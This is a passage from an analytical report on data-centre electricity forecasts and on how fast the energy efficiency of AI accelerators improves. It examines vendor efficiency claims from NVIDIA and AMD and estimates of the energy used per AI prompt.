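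Not everyone accepts that worldwide use was so flat. In *Data center energy and AI in 2025*, Mytton (2025) considers only two research groups' global models credible, those of Masanet's group and of Hintemann and Hinterholzer. Hintemann and Hinterholzer estimate that the world's data centres used 350–500 TWh in 2021, while the International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates 240–340 TWh for 2022. Growth after 2018 could explain some of the gap between these estimates and the 205 TWh for 2018, but reaching even 350 TWh by 2021 would require an increase of about 70% in three years. Compute instances are also an imperfect measure of output, because a virtual machine in 2018 may not have done the same amount of computing as one in 2010.

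### The opposite error

Forecasters can just as easily assume too much progress. Someone who expects efficiency to double every 1.6 years when it doubles every 2.6 years will understate electricity use by a factor of 2.3 after five years and 5.3 after ten. In the example with 100-fold growth in demand, this forecaster would tell a utility to expect 30% more electricity use, but use would grow sevenfold. An analyst would have made this error by applying the 1.57-year doubling time from the 2011 article by Koomey and colleagues to the 2010s.

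Berkeley Lab's 2016 projection was too low, though apparently for a different reason. Shehabi and colleagues expected US data centres to use about 73 TWh in 2020, barely more than the 70 TWh they estimated for 2014. Shehabi, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, found that use had already reached 76 TWh in 2018 and rose to 176 TWh in 2023. Their new estimates for 2018–2020 are higher than every scenario in the 2016 report.

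The earlier projection was too low, even though its starting point was too high. With better data, the researchers lowered their estimate for 2014 to about 60 TWh. The original estimate was too high partly because of a small group of very large servers. The researchers had extended an old trend in these servers' power use over many years, which gave wattages higher than those of any manufacturer's products.

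Shehabi and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the rise of AI, which the 2016 scenarios did not include. Servers with AI accelerators used less than 2 TWh in 2017 and more than 40 TWh in 2023. The shortfall therefore came from unforeseen demand rather than a wrong doubling time.

But AI servers account for somewhat less than half of the rise of about 116 TWh in total use between 2016 and 2023, even with their share of cooling and other overhead. Conventional servers' electricity use grew from about 30 TWh in 2014 to nearly 60 TWh in 2023. The 2016 report had assumed that server shipments would grow only 3% a year.

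Extra conventional servers could mean that people wanted more computing than expected, or that each new server did less additional work than expected. The two look the same in a model built on shipments, because slower efficiency growth appears as a need for more machines. Slower efficiency growth may therefore have contributed, but the reports do not test this.

According to Koomey's 2020 summary of the global study, efficiency could still improve enough to keep data centers' electricity use roughly constant through the next doubling of computing demand after 2018, if companies and governments kept pushing for it. In the United States, data centers' electricity use more than doubled between 2018 and 2023.

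### How current forecasts handle efficiency

Berkeley Lab's latest forecast hardly uses computations per kilowatt-hour at all. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, estimate that US data centres used 192 TWh in 2024 and will use 649 TWh in 2030, with an outer range of 521 to 843. Their method is:

electricity = number of machines in use × average power per machine × hours × PUE

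The number of machines comes from market researchers' shipment forecasts. These researchers can't know the specifications of 2029 chips, so they count future high-end accelerators in units of NVIDIA's current B300. Each unit represents a fixed amount of silicon. They chose this unit because silicon supply currently limits how many accelerators manufacturers can sell. Power use rises roughly in proportion to the amount of silicon.

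With this method, forecasters do not need to guess future efficiency. If the next generation of chips does twice as much computing with the same silicon and power, the forecast for electricity use does not change. But forecasters must still assume that customers will buy all the silicon on offer, however much computing each piece provides. If greater efficiency led customers to buy less, the forecast would not reflect this until market researchers revised their shipment figures. Those revisions can be large. Recent forecasts of accelerator shipments in 2030 are as much as 50% lower than earlier ones, while revenue forecasts have risen, because manufacturers are selling fewer but more powerful units.

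The forecast has electricity use growing 3.4-fold in six years. For that to happen, the amount of computing would have to grow about 17-fold if the efficiency of the machines in use doubled every 2.6 years, or about 48-fold if it doubled every 1.57 years. Whether the forecast seems too high or too low therefore depends on how much growth in computing the reader expects. Smith and colleagues conclude that growth in demand will more than offset the gains in computations per unit of energy.

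Typical-use efficiency affects the lab's result more directly. The lab assumes that by 2030 servers answering AI users' requests will be only 20% busy on average, because companies must have enough of them for peak hours. It also assumes that an idle AI server draws 20% of its rated power. Raising both figures to 30% increases the 2030 total to 782 TWh, the largest change among the four alternatives the lab tested. In the 2024 report, the lab assumed that these servers were 40% busy. It lowered that figure on the advice of industry experts, but has little measured data to check the new one against.

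The Electric Power Research Institute's *Powering Intelligence 2026* uses data on operating capacity, construction and announced plans to project that data centres will use 9% to 17% of US electricity in 2030, a range 60% higher than in its previous scenarios. Smith and colleagues note that the IEA's 2025 forecast for the United States, about 430 TWh in 2030, is far below theirs despite a broadly similar method. They attribute the difference to assumptions about shipments.

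Estimates of current electricity use, from which forecasts start, also still differ. McCarthy (2026) cites the Energy Institute's estimate that US data centres used nearly 313 TWh in 2025, which is about a third more than the roughly 234 TWh implied by the Berkeley Lab forecast for that year. Official statistics are becoming more detailed. In 2000 Mills complained that the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) put most information technology in commercial buildings into a category called "other". The EIA now models data-centre servers separately from other commercial computing, according to OK Energy Today's *Data center electricity use on the rise* (2026).

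Some critics of high forecasts rely on very fast efficiency growth. Lovins (2025), who argued with Mills in 1999, writes that the technical efficiency of AI quadruples roughly every year and warns of an overbuild costing hundreds of billions of dollars. That rate means doubling every six months, far faster than any of the long-run rates for hardware. A forecaster who applied it to all computing for several years would risk greatly underestimating electricity use, because the assumed gain would reach 4,096-fold in six years.

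In a March 2026 guide for regulators, written with the energy group GridLab, Koomey writes that growth in service demand and gains in efficiency are both uncertain, and he does not commit to one efficiency rate. He advises regulators and utilities to examine the assumptions behind any forecast of explosive growth. He also warns that developers may submit inflated or duplicate requests to connect to the grid. In the August 2026 slides, he quotes the head of the power company Vistra, who thinks the queues of connection requests may be three to five times too long. That error would be in the demand estimate, so a better efficiency assumption would not correct it.

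Koomey thinks conventional forecasts are probably at the high end of the plausible range, and recommends scenarios in which AI's electricity use declines in the longer term. This is a judgement about how demand, supply and efficiency will develop, and is not derived from the historical trend. NVIDIA paid for an earlier guide that Koomey co-wrote, the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers* (2025), and AMD, Amazon and Microsoft have funded Koomey's other work on data centres' electricity use.

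The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (2026) explains that overly high forecasts can lead to needless investment and higher bills for customers, while overly low ones increase the risk of blackouts. Koomey adds that utilities have two reasons to prefer a high forecast, since they worry more about blackouts and also earn money from new investment.

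## Do AI accelerators continue the trend?

Published doubling times for the efficiency of AI accelerators range from about six months to three years. The shortest would mean that AI hardware is improving about three times as fast as computers did under the original Koomey's law, and the longest about half as fast. The estimates differ because some compare chips at a fixed number format, while others also count gains from changes of format, better software and faster links between chips.

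### Epoch AI's two rates

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, has published two different rates of improvement in the energy efficiency of AI accelerators. *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) covers accelerators that AI researchers commonly used between 2010 and 2023. It divides the peak speed of 43 of them by their rated power and finds that efficiency in 32-bit arithmetic (FP32) doubled every 3.0 years, with a 90% range of 2.7 to 3.3. Rahman (2024), in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, reported that the efficiency of leading GPUs and TPUs (Google's accelerators) had doubled every two years. Epoch AI's overview page *AI energy use*, with entries up to September 2026, still gives this faster rate, as a gain of roughly 40% a year.

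Over a decade, the slower rate gives a tenfold gain and the faster one a 32-fold gain. The rates differ partly because the 2023 study includes every accelerator in its sample, while Rahman includes only the leading ones. The type of arithmetic probably matters more. The 2023 rate is for ordinary FP32 and leaves out matrix units, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers in one step. AI programs consist mostly of such multiplications. In the 2023 data, 16-bit arithmetic on matrix units ran on average about eight times as fast as ordinary FP32 on the same chip. At the rate FP32 speeds were rising, an eightfold gain would take about seven years.

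FP32 performance can be a misleading measure of efficiency. In the 2023 study, NVIDIA's L40, which is made for graphics as well as AI, had the highest FP32 efficiency, at 302 GFLOP/s per watt. NVIDIA's H100, the leading AI chip of the time, reached only about 94 in FP32, but about 1,400 in 16-bit arithmetic on its matrix units.

Del Sozzo's group at MIT found faster progress than Epoch AI did, in speed as well as efficiency. Epoch AI's Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, estimates that 16-bit speed grows 36% a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the speed of the fastest NVIDIA chips doubles every 1.43 years, or grows 62% a year. They argue that broader samples give too much weight to chips few people use, and that matrix and ordinary operations belong in one series.

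The 1.57-year doubling time for 16-bit efficiency in the MIT data includes gains from two steps that NVIDIA cannot repeat, the move to 16-bit hardware and the 2017 addition of matrix units, which it calls Tensor Cores. Including these gains fairly describes what buyers got, but later chips are a better guide to how fast efficiency grows without such steps.

### Three generations, one format at a time

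NVIDIA's last three generations of data-centre chips are Hopper (2022), Blackwell (2024) and Rubin (2026). The blog post *NVIDIA's Compute Magic* (gu-log, 2026) cites a comparison by the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, in which speed per watt rose about 47% from Hopper to Blackwell and 83% from Blackwell to Rubin. These figures are for dense FP8 (8-bit arithmetic without sparsity).

Both figures follow from the chips' ratings. According to Patel and Nishball (2025), in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, the H100 uses 700 watts and the Blackwell chip in NVIDIA's GB200 system 1,200. The H100's peak FP8 speed is 1.98 PFLOP/s and the GB200 chip's is 5, so:

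(5 ÷ 1,200) ÷ (1.98 ÷ 700) = 1.47

For Rubin, Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin*, give 3.5 times the GB200's FP8 speed and a maximum power of 2,300 watts:

3.5 ÷ (2,300 ÷ 1,200) = 1.83

Operators can also run Rubin at 1,800 watts, the setting NVIDIA considers most efficient. NVIDIA says the chip can reach the same peak speed at either setting, in which case the gain over Blackwell is 133% instead of 83%. The table applies the same calculation to the other formats.

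| Chip | Power | FP16, trillion operations per joule | FP8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (2022) | 700 W | 1.4 | 2.8 | – |
| GB200 (2024) | 1,200 W | 2.1 | 4.2 | 8.3 |
| Rubin (2026) | 1,800 W | 2.2 | 9.7 | 19.4 |
| Rubin (2026) | 2,300 W | 1.7 | 7.6 | 15.2 |

gu-log takes the step from 47% to 83% as a sign that progress is speeding up. In FP16 the opposite happened. Rubin does at most 7% more 16-bit arithmetic per joule than the GB200 chip, and at full power 17% less.

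Chu and colleagues attribute the split to Rubin's design. Rubin has 40% more processing blocks than Blackwell and a clock that runs 25% faster. NVIDIA also doubled the width of the matrix units, but only for FP8 and FP4, giving those formats a combined speedup of 1.4 × 1.25 × 2 = 3.5 times. FP16 did not get the doubling, so its speed rose by a factor of only 1.6 while the chip's maximum power rose by a factor of 1.9. Chu and colleagues read NVIDIA's choice as a bet that most AI work will move to formats with fewer bits.

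From the H100 to Rubin took four years. Depending on Rubin's power setting, efficiency over that time doubled:

- every 6 to 13 years in FP16
- every 2.2 to 2.8 years in FP8
- every 1.4 to 1.6 years if the comparison uses the smallest floating-point format each chip supports, FP8 on the H100 and FP4 on Rubin

The FP8 rate is very close to the doubling every 2.6 years that Koomey found for computers in general after 2000. The last rate matches the old doubling every 1.57 years, but only if a 4-bit operation is counted as equal to an 8-bit one.

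Epoch AI's growth rate of 40% a year roughly holds for these chips in FP8, which designers are still improving, but no longer in the 16-bit format in which Rahman compared the most efficient chips. At that rate, the H100's 1.4 trillion FP16 operations per joule would have grown to 5.4 trillion by 2026. Rubin reaches 2.2 trillion and AMD's MI350X 2.3 trillion, hardly more than the 2.1 trillion that Rahman reported for Meta's MTIA chip in 2024. In FP8, the same growth would take the H100's 2.8 trillion to 10.9 trillion, and Rubin comes close with 9.7 trillion.

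FP16 figures now measure a part of the chip that designers no longer favour, just as the Green500's 64-bit figures do. FP8 is the fairest single format for comparing these years because all three generations support it and NVIDIA kept improving it. But part of its gain on Rubin came from NVIDIA giving FP8 a larger share of the chip, and that share cannot keep growing.

### What AMD and NVIDIA report

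Manufacturers report much larger gains. AMD's *Advancing Data Center Sustainability* reports a 38-fold gain from 2020 to 2025, an estimated fourfold gain from 2024 to 2026, and a target of a 20-fold gain from 2024 to 2030. NVIDIA's *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt* reports a millionfold gain over six generations, up to 50-fold from Hopper to Blackwell Ultra (the 2025 version of Blackwell), and up to tenfold from Blackwell to Rubin.

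NVIDIA's figures are for inference, which means running a trained model. They count tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Tokens per second per megawatt is the same as tokens per megajoule, so the measure resembles operations per joule but counts the model's output instead of the arithmetic operations that produce it.

| Comparison | Gain | Doubling time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
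| AMD nodes, 2020–2025 | 38-fold | 0.95 years | Measured speeds, rated power |
| AMD racks, 2024–2026 | 4-fold | 1.0 years | Partly measured, partly modelled |
| AMD racks, 2024–2030 | 20-fold | 1.4 years | Target based on product plans |
| NVIDIA, Hopper to Blackwell Ultra, 2022–2025 | Up to 50-fold | 0.5 years | Benchmark runs of DeepSeek-R1 |
| NVIDIA, Blackwell to Rubin, 2024–2026 | Up to 10-fold | 0.6 years | Company figure for Kimi K2 |
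| NVIDIA, six generations | 1,000,000-fold | 0.5 years, if they run from Pascal (2016) to Rubin (2026) | Company summary figure |

### How AMD gets 38-fold

AMD's figure for 2020–2025 describes a node with one processor and four GPUs. AMD measured how fast the node multiplies large matrices, using 64-bit arithmetic for scientific computing and formats such as FP16 for AI training. It divided these speeds by the rated power of the parts and adjusted for idle time and the PUE. It then averaged the two results, weighting each by the electricity it expected that market to use, which gave AI a weight of 87%.

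So only the speeds are measured, not the power, and multiplying matrices is the easiest work for a GPU to do at close to full speed. MLPerf Power, a stricter benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, requires participating companies to meter the whole system's electricity use while it runs a standard AI task.

The starting point also inflates the rate. AMD's 2020 node used the MI50, a 2018 GPU without matrix units, while its 2021 node used the MI100, which had them. AMD's score almost quadrupled between those two nodes. It then rose 9.7-fold from 2021 to 2025, doubling every 1.2 years, and it rose 34% in the last of those years.

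For its 2030 target, AMD changed the unit it measures from a node to a rack, a cabinet of servers with its own network switches, storage, fans and pumps. A rack is a better unit because GPUs use only about 40% of the power in AI data centres, according to an Epoch AI estimate. If GPUs alone became twice as efficient, the same work would take only about 20% less electricity.

AMD measures a rack's performance with a weighted index that counts training and inference equally. For training, the weights are 70% for arithmetic, 20% for bandwidth between GPUs and 10% for memory bandwidth. For inference, they are 50% for memory bandwidth, 35% for arithmetic and 15% for bandwidth between GPUs.

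The index also assumes that customers keep moving to formats with fewer bits:

| Share of operations | Training, 2024 | Training, 2026 | Inference, 2024 | Inference, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 93% | 65% | 66% | 15% |
| 8-bit | 7% | 32% | 34% | 45% |
| 4-bit | 0% | 3% | 0% | 40% |

If halving the bits doubles the speed, this shift makes arithmetic about 1.2 times as fast for training and 1.7 times as fast for inference, even without any improvement in the chips. AMD based the training shares on Epoch AI's data and the inference shares on its engineers' judgement. The 2026 score also relies on modelled speeds for the MI455X, for which AMD lacked full measurements in mid-August. AMD expects the final results to be within 5% of the model. It says the fourfold gain is ahead of its schedule, which called for about a threefold gain by then.

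Koomey helped AMD with both goals. His consultancy worked with AMD on the data behind the 2020–2025 figure, and AMD later commissioned him to analyse industry trends and refine the method for 2030. AMD says Koomey validated that method, and he lists AMD as a client. The validation covers only how AMD does the calculation, and the 2030 figure is still based on product plans rather than measurements.

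AMD estimates that its 20-fold target exceeds the industry's trend from 2018 to 2025 by almost three times. If that means the trend would produce about a sevenfold gain in six years, the industry's doubling time was about 2.1 years. This is close to the two years that Epoch AI found using a different method. AMD claims that it will now do much better than the industry's recent trend.

AMD illustrates the target with a training run of about 10²⁵ operations, typical of an AI model in 2025. It calculates that 570 racks from 2024 could finish the run in two weeks using 9 gigawatt-hours, and that two racks from 2030 could finish it in the same time using 0.45 gigawatt-hours. Each 2030 rack would do 285 times as much work with a twentieth of the energy per operation, so it would draw about 14 times as much power, roughly 670 kilowatts instead of 47. In this example, the 2024 racks would average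 about 0.3 trillion operations per joule for sustained work on a complete system, well below the peaks on chip data sheets.

### Dally's thousandfold

NVIDIA's chief scientist, Bill Dally, gave a breakdown of an earlier claim in *Hardware for Deep Learning*, a talk at the Hot Chips conference in 2023. Over ten years, from the K20X of 2012 to the H100, the inference speed of a single NVIDIA GPU had risen about 1,000-fold. Dally divided the gain into four factors:

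| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Fewer bits per number | 16 |
| Complex instructions, including matrix operations | 12.5 |
| Smaller transistors | 2.5 |
| Sparsity | 2 |
| All four multiplied | 1,000 |

Chip manufacturing moved through several generations in those years, from 28 nanometres to 5, and the smaller transistors contributed the factor of 2.5. Under Dennard scaling, a decade of shrinking would have contributed far more. TechInsights' *It's Getting Hot In Here*, written when the H100 was new, explains that chip foundries claim a 20–30% cut in power per transistor with each generation, and that this figure overstates the gain because it ignores the rising resistance of the wires.

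The factor of 16 comes from going from 32 bits to 8. A multiplier circuit combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, so its size and energy use grow roughly with the square of the number of bits. An 8-bit multiplier therefore needs about a sixteenth of the circuitry and energy of a 32-bit one. Using 8 bits saves less on moving numbers to and from memory, because the energy for that is proportional to the number of bits.

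Complex instructions save energy by doing more arithmetic for each instruction's overhead. Before a processor can multiply, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and collect the numbers. By Dally's figures, this uses about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) on an older manufacturing process, while a 16-bit multiplication and addition uses 1.5. Overhead therefore accounts for 95% of the energy a simple instruction uses. A matrix instruction starts many multiplications at once. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the first Tensor Cores did 64 multiplications and additions per clock cycle. The largest matrix instruction in Dally's comparison uses 160 picojoules for arithmetic and the same 30 for overhead.

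Dally's factors describe speed, so they need a correction for power. The K20X is rated at 235 watts and the H100 at 700, so efficiency rose about 340-fold, doubling every 1.2 years. Without the factors for fewer bits and sparsity, the gain is about tenfold, a doubling every three years. That happens to match Epoch AI's FP32 rate, although Epoch AI left out matrix units and this calculation includes them.

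There is little reason to count the factor of 2 for sparsity, because programmers had to set two of every four values in a model to zero to get it, which made the models less accurate. Chu and colleagues report that programmers mostly ignored the feature, and that AMD removed it for some small formats on the MI355X to save space on the chip. Rubin instead applies a similar pattern to the intermediate results of a calculation, so the model doesn't need retraining. But according to *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026), NVIDIA has published no data on how this affects accuracy.

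Del Sozzo and colleagues criticize comparisons of performance across different number formats. "Huang's law", named after NVIDIA's chief executive, describes the growth of GPU performance using FP16, FP8 and FP4 figures in a single series. They calculate that this nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress.

### Taking the 50-fold claim apart

The gain from Hopper to Blackwell Ultra is larger than the chips' ratings can explain. NVIDIA took its figure from InferenceX, a benchmark that SemiAnalysis runs on NVIDIA and AMD machines with help from both companies' engineers. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) reports that a chip in NVIDIA's GB300 system produced up to 100 times as many tokens as an H100. The GB300's chips use up to 1,400 watts, twice as much as the H100, so dividing the measured speedup by this estimated difference in power gives a gain of up to about 50-fold per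 watt.

The 100-fold figure compares the GB300 running in FP4 with the H100 running in FP8. With both in FP8, the gain was 65-fold per chip, or about 32-fold per watt, so the change of format accounts for a factor of only about 1.5.

Based on their specifications, the GB300 does about 1.3 times as much FP8 arithmetic per joule as the H100 and moves about 1.2 times as much data from memory per joule. The remaining factor of about 25 comes mostly from the speed at which each user receives tokens.

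To produce one token, a system must read a large part of the model from memory. If it serves many users at once, it reads the model once for the whole batch, so each user's share of the energy is small. But a large batch makes every user wait longer, so an operator who promises fast answers must use small batches, which raises the energy per token. Patel and colleagues compare the large batch to a bus and the small one to a racing car.

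The 100-fold gain occurs at 116 tokens a second per user. The H100 is close to its limit at that speed, so it uses a lot of energy per token, which makes the gain very large. At 40 tokens a second, the gain per dollar was 9.7-fold, compared with 65-fold at 116. The 9.7-fold gain is roughly eightfold per watt after adjusting for the newer chips' higher cost and power. Mid-market DeepSeek-R1 providers served users at about 35 tokens a second, so the smaller gain was closer to ordinary use.

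Even an eightfold gain in three years means doubling every year. Using fewer bits per number and the chips' own improvement explain a factor of about 2.4 to 3.8, depending on whether memory or arithmetic is the bottleneck. Faster links between GPUs explain much of the rest. An H100 server connects eight GPUs at high speed, and a GB300 rack connects 72. DeepSeek-R1 has about 670 billion parameters, the numbers that make up the model. Forty GPUs split into five groups of eight need five copies of the model, and each group must read its own. A larger group can share one copy, so each GPU reads less for every token.

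Patel and colleagues could isolate this effect because NVIDIA sells nearly the same Blackwell chip in both a 72-GPU rack and an eight-GPU server. At 60 tokens a second per user, each chip in the rack produced almost three times as many tokens as a chip in the server. At 130 tokens a second, the advantage nearly disappeared because the batches were so small that eight GPUs were enough.

The gain also depends on the AI model being run. NVIDIA's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* reports a gain over Hopper of up to 20-fold for GLM5.1 and up to tenfold for Kimi K2.6. The 50-fold figure for DeepSeek-R1 compares the same two hardware generations. The doubling time is about six months with DeepSeek-R1 and eleven with Kimi K2.6.

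### Software, and the baseline for Rubin

Better software raises efficiency on chips already installed. Patel and Nishball followed the training of a model the size of GPT-3 on 128 H100s through 2024. The chips did useful 16-bit arithmetic at 34% of their peak speed in January and 54% in December, so training ran 57% faster.

In the same tests, training with the December software took 3.63 joules per token in 16-bit arithmetic and 2.46 in 8-bit arithmetic (FP8). FP8 doubles the chip's peak speed, but it cut the energy per token by only about a third because the program reached just 39.5% of the higher peak. The energy figures include the whole system and the building's overhead, and are based on estimated power.

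Because software keeps improving, a comparison between generations also depends on when each was tested. In July 2026 the cloud company CoreWeave reported that a pre-production Rubin rack produced ten times as many tokens per megawatt as the GB200, but the GB200 results were from 2025. Ibarra and colleagues repeated the comparison using a GB300 with July 2026 software. Rubin's advantage was about twofold at speeds up to 100 tokens a second per user, about fourfold around 200, and 5.4-fold at 300, the highest speed the GB300 can reach.

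A twofold gain is roughly in line with the chips' ratings. Rubin has 1.4 to 1.8 times the FP4 speed per watt of the GB300 and 1.7 to 2.1 times the memory bandwidth per watt. At moderate speeds, the latest generation's gain therefore comes mostly from the chip and amounts to one doubling in about a year.

CoreWeave's use of the older results is defensible. Rubin's software was new in 2026, as Blackwell's had been in 2025, so the comparison treats the two systems equally. But a buyer in July 2026 had to choose between Rubin and a Blackwell system with mature software. NVIDIA has claimed larger gains for longer tasks. At Hot Chips 2026, ServeTheHome reports, NVIDIA cited a 10- to 30-fold gain over the GB300 for a newer DeepSeek model working with more than 140,000 tokens of text at a time. Rubin's larger memory bandwidth helps most on such work.

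### Does cheaper arithmetic count?

One approach is to compare only operations of the same precision. Multiplying two 4-bit numbers takes less work than multiplying two 16-bit numbers, so the efficiency gained by switching from 16-bit to 4-bit reflects an easier task as well as a better machine. By this measure, the old pace has not returned. FP8 efficiency doubled every 2.2 to 2.8 years from Hopper to Rubin, and FP32 efficiency doubled every three years before that.

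The other reading is that engineers have always made computing more efficient by whatever means they found. Multiplications are useful only for the results they produce, so if a model gives equally good answers in FP4, the extra bits were unnecessary. The original Koomey's law did not hold the operation fixed either. The tests in Nordhaus's index changed as machines did, and the measured gains include the one-time switch to CMOS.

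That index did give some credit for precision. The Moravec formula that Nordhaus used as a check gives a machine more credit per operation if its words are longer. For a chip with Rubin's 288 gigabytes of memory, switching from 32-bit to 4-bit words would cut the credit per operation by just under a quarter. The gain in speed from such a change is many times larger. Most of the improvement from smaller formats would therefore count by the standards of the original data.

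But the useful-work reading holds only if the work stays equally useful. Patel and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 scored very slightly better in FP8 than in FP4. They tested it on simple mathematics problems that most models now solve, and warn that users may notice losses that such tests miss. Counting tokens, unlike counting operations, also has the problem that a token from a better model is worth more than one from a weaker model.

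Measures of arithmetic can also understate progress. For Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, Jason Li estimated that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. The index of agent capacity also counts memory and the links between chips, which FLOP/s leaves out. Both figures describe total capacity, not efficiency, but they suggest that recent chips have become better balanced for inference than their arithmetic speeds show.

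The useful-work figure is the right one for estimating the energy that an AI service used last year, as long as it comes from the models and speeds that people actually used. The like-for-like rate is safer for a forecast, because several of the other gains are close to their limits.

### Which gains can engineers repeat?

Reducing the number of bits per number has the clearest limit. Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and only two more are possible before a number has a single bit. A 4-bit format can represent only 16 values. Rubin can store a model's numbers in about three bits each by keeping a table of eight values for every block of 512 numbers and recording which of the eight each number uses. But it converts them back to FP8 before multiplying, so this saves memory and data movement but doesn't reduce the energy used for arithmetic.

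However, much existing work has yet to move to the smallest number formats. Epoch AI found that earlier formats took three to four years to come into wide use. Using AMD's 2026 shares of work in each format, and assuming that each halving of the bits per number doubles the speed, moving everything to FP4 would make arithmetic 3.3 times as fast for training and 1.9 times as fast for inference. Operators could make this large gain only once, and training may never move completely because it needs more precision.

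Matrix units now offer less room for further efficiency gains. In Dally's figures, overhead was already down to 30 picojoules for every 160 picojoules of arithmetic, so eliminating it completely would improve efficiency by about 19%.

Programs for a new chip design start out inefficient, so better software can help with each generation, but these gains do not add up from one generation to the next. A program that reaches 54% of a chip's peak can become at most 1.85 times as fast through better use of the hardware. Changing how a model works can bring larger gains. In multi-token prediction, for example, a model drafts several tokens ahead and then checks them together. In one test by Patel and colleagues, this cut the cost per token by more than three-quarters.

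The efficiency gains from better cooling are nearly exhausted. NVIDIA gives a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.25 for Blackwell systems and 1.1 for Rubin. That improves efficiency by 14%, and reaching the minimum PUE of 1.0 would add at most another 10%. Larger groups of linked GPUs may still help as models grow, though the benefit shrinks once a model fits comfortably into one group.

The improvements that engineers can repeat come more slowly. They include smaller transistors, more memory bandwidth per watt, and layouts that move data over shorter distances. Some of the apparent progress in chips also came from using more silicon. SemiAnalysis calculated in 2024 that Blackwell's B200 had only 14% more FP16 speed per square millimetre of silicon than its predecessor, and attributed most of the generation's gain to more silicon and fewer bits per number. Running more silicon at a lower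 speed saves energy, but each chip costs more to make.

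## Does falling energy per AI task hold down total electricity use?

Falling energy per task has not held down total electricity use so far. The energy an AI system needs for a simple written answer has fallen much faster than Koomey's law would predict, but AI-focused data centres still used about 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. More people are using AI and giving it tasks that need far more computing. Researchers disagree about whether the falling energy per task caused some of that extra demand.

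### How a task can improve faster than a chip

Besides using better chips, engineers can save energy on an AI task by reducing the number of operations it needs and keeping existing chips busier.

Smaller models need fewer operations. In distillation, engineers train a small model to imitate a large one. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka et al., 2025) reports that this has cut energy use five- to tenfold. A mixture-of-experts model also needs fewer operations because it uses only a few of its parts for each token. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang et al., 2025) reports that this cuts computation and data transfer 10- to 100-fold.

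Operators can also save energy by handling more queries in each batch. Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, found that data-centre chips gave 11 to 20 times as many correct answers per joule with 64 queries at a time as with one. Another way to save energy is to use software that sends easy questions to small models. In a simulated day with 80.2 million queries, software that chose the right model 80% of the time cut energy use by 64% compared with sending every query to one large model.

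Such gains multiply when they do not overlap, so three separate twofold savings cut energy per task to one-eighth. At one doubling every 2.6 years, better hardware alone would take almost eight years to achieve the same reduction.

### Google's 33-fold fall in a year

Elsworth and colleagues, all at Google, measured the energy used by the machines behind the Gemini chatbot and divided it by the number of prompts. In May 2025 the median text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh), about as much as a television uses in nine seconds. A year earlier the median prompt used 33 times as much, about 8 Wh.

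Accelerators used 0.14 of the 0.24 Wh. The servers' ordinary processors and memory used 0.06, idle machines 0.02, and cooling and other overhead 0.02. Many benchmarks count only the accelerators and keep them very busy. By that standard, the same prompt used 0.10 Wh. Both figures exclude training, data storage, the outside network and the user's own device.

Google's researchers calculated each model's average energy per prompt, ranked the models by that average, and reported the average for the model that served the middle prompt, rather than the median of individual prompts. The figure can therefore drop sharply when Google moves typical prompts to a smaller model. Multiplying it by the number of prompts would also underestimate total energy use, because a small share of prompts uses a disproportionate share of the energy.

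The energy Google uses per prompt fell by 97% in a year. Google attributes a 23-fold reduction to better models and a 1.4-fold reduction to busier machines. Together these make a 32-fold reduction, which leaves almost nothing to attribute to new chips. Google's data centres as a whole deliver just over six times as much computing per unit of electricity as they did five years earlier, a doubling about every 1.9 years. That is a good rate for hardware, but it would have cut the energy per prompt by only about 30% in that year.

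### From 3 watt-hours to 0.3

Oviedo and colleagues, all at Microsoft, reached a similar figure by calculation. Their study, which also appeared in the journal Joule, models openly available AI systems running on busy servers:

energy per query = PUE × server power × output tokens ÷ tokens per second

A server with eight H100 chips draws about 7.1 kilowatts in heavy use. If it produces 2,300 tokens a second across all users, each token takes 3.1 joules and a 300-token answer takes 930 joules. With a PUE of 1.2, the total is 0.31 Wh, the study's median for models with more than 200 billion parameters. The middle half of the estimates runs from 0.16 to 0.60 Wh.

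The Microsoft figure covers only text and relies on speeds from NVIDIA's own benchmarks. It excludes training, spare machines and most networking. To estimate totals, the researchers add 31% for uneven demand, spare machines and networking. They find that a billion queries a day would use 0.73 gigawatt-hours daily. Without the 31%, the average is 0.56 watt-hours per query, almost twice the median, because long answers raise the average.

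Both companies' figures are about a tenth of the best-known earlier estimate, 2.9 Wh per ChatGPT query, which the researcher Alex de Vries made in 2023. According to Elsworth and colleagues, that estimate was based on a model with 175 billion parameters running on NVIDIA's A100 chips. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated 0.3 Wh per query for a newer model running on H100 chips and thought to use about 100 billion parameters per token.

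Some of that drop is real. A model that uses 100 billion parameters instead of 175 billion needs about 1.75 times fewer operations per token. At 40% a year, chip efficiency would have roughly doubled in the two years between the A100 and the H100. Together these changes explain a factor of about 3.4. The remaining factor of about 2.8 would come from different assumptions about how companies run their chips and how long the answers are.

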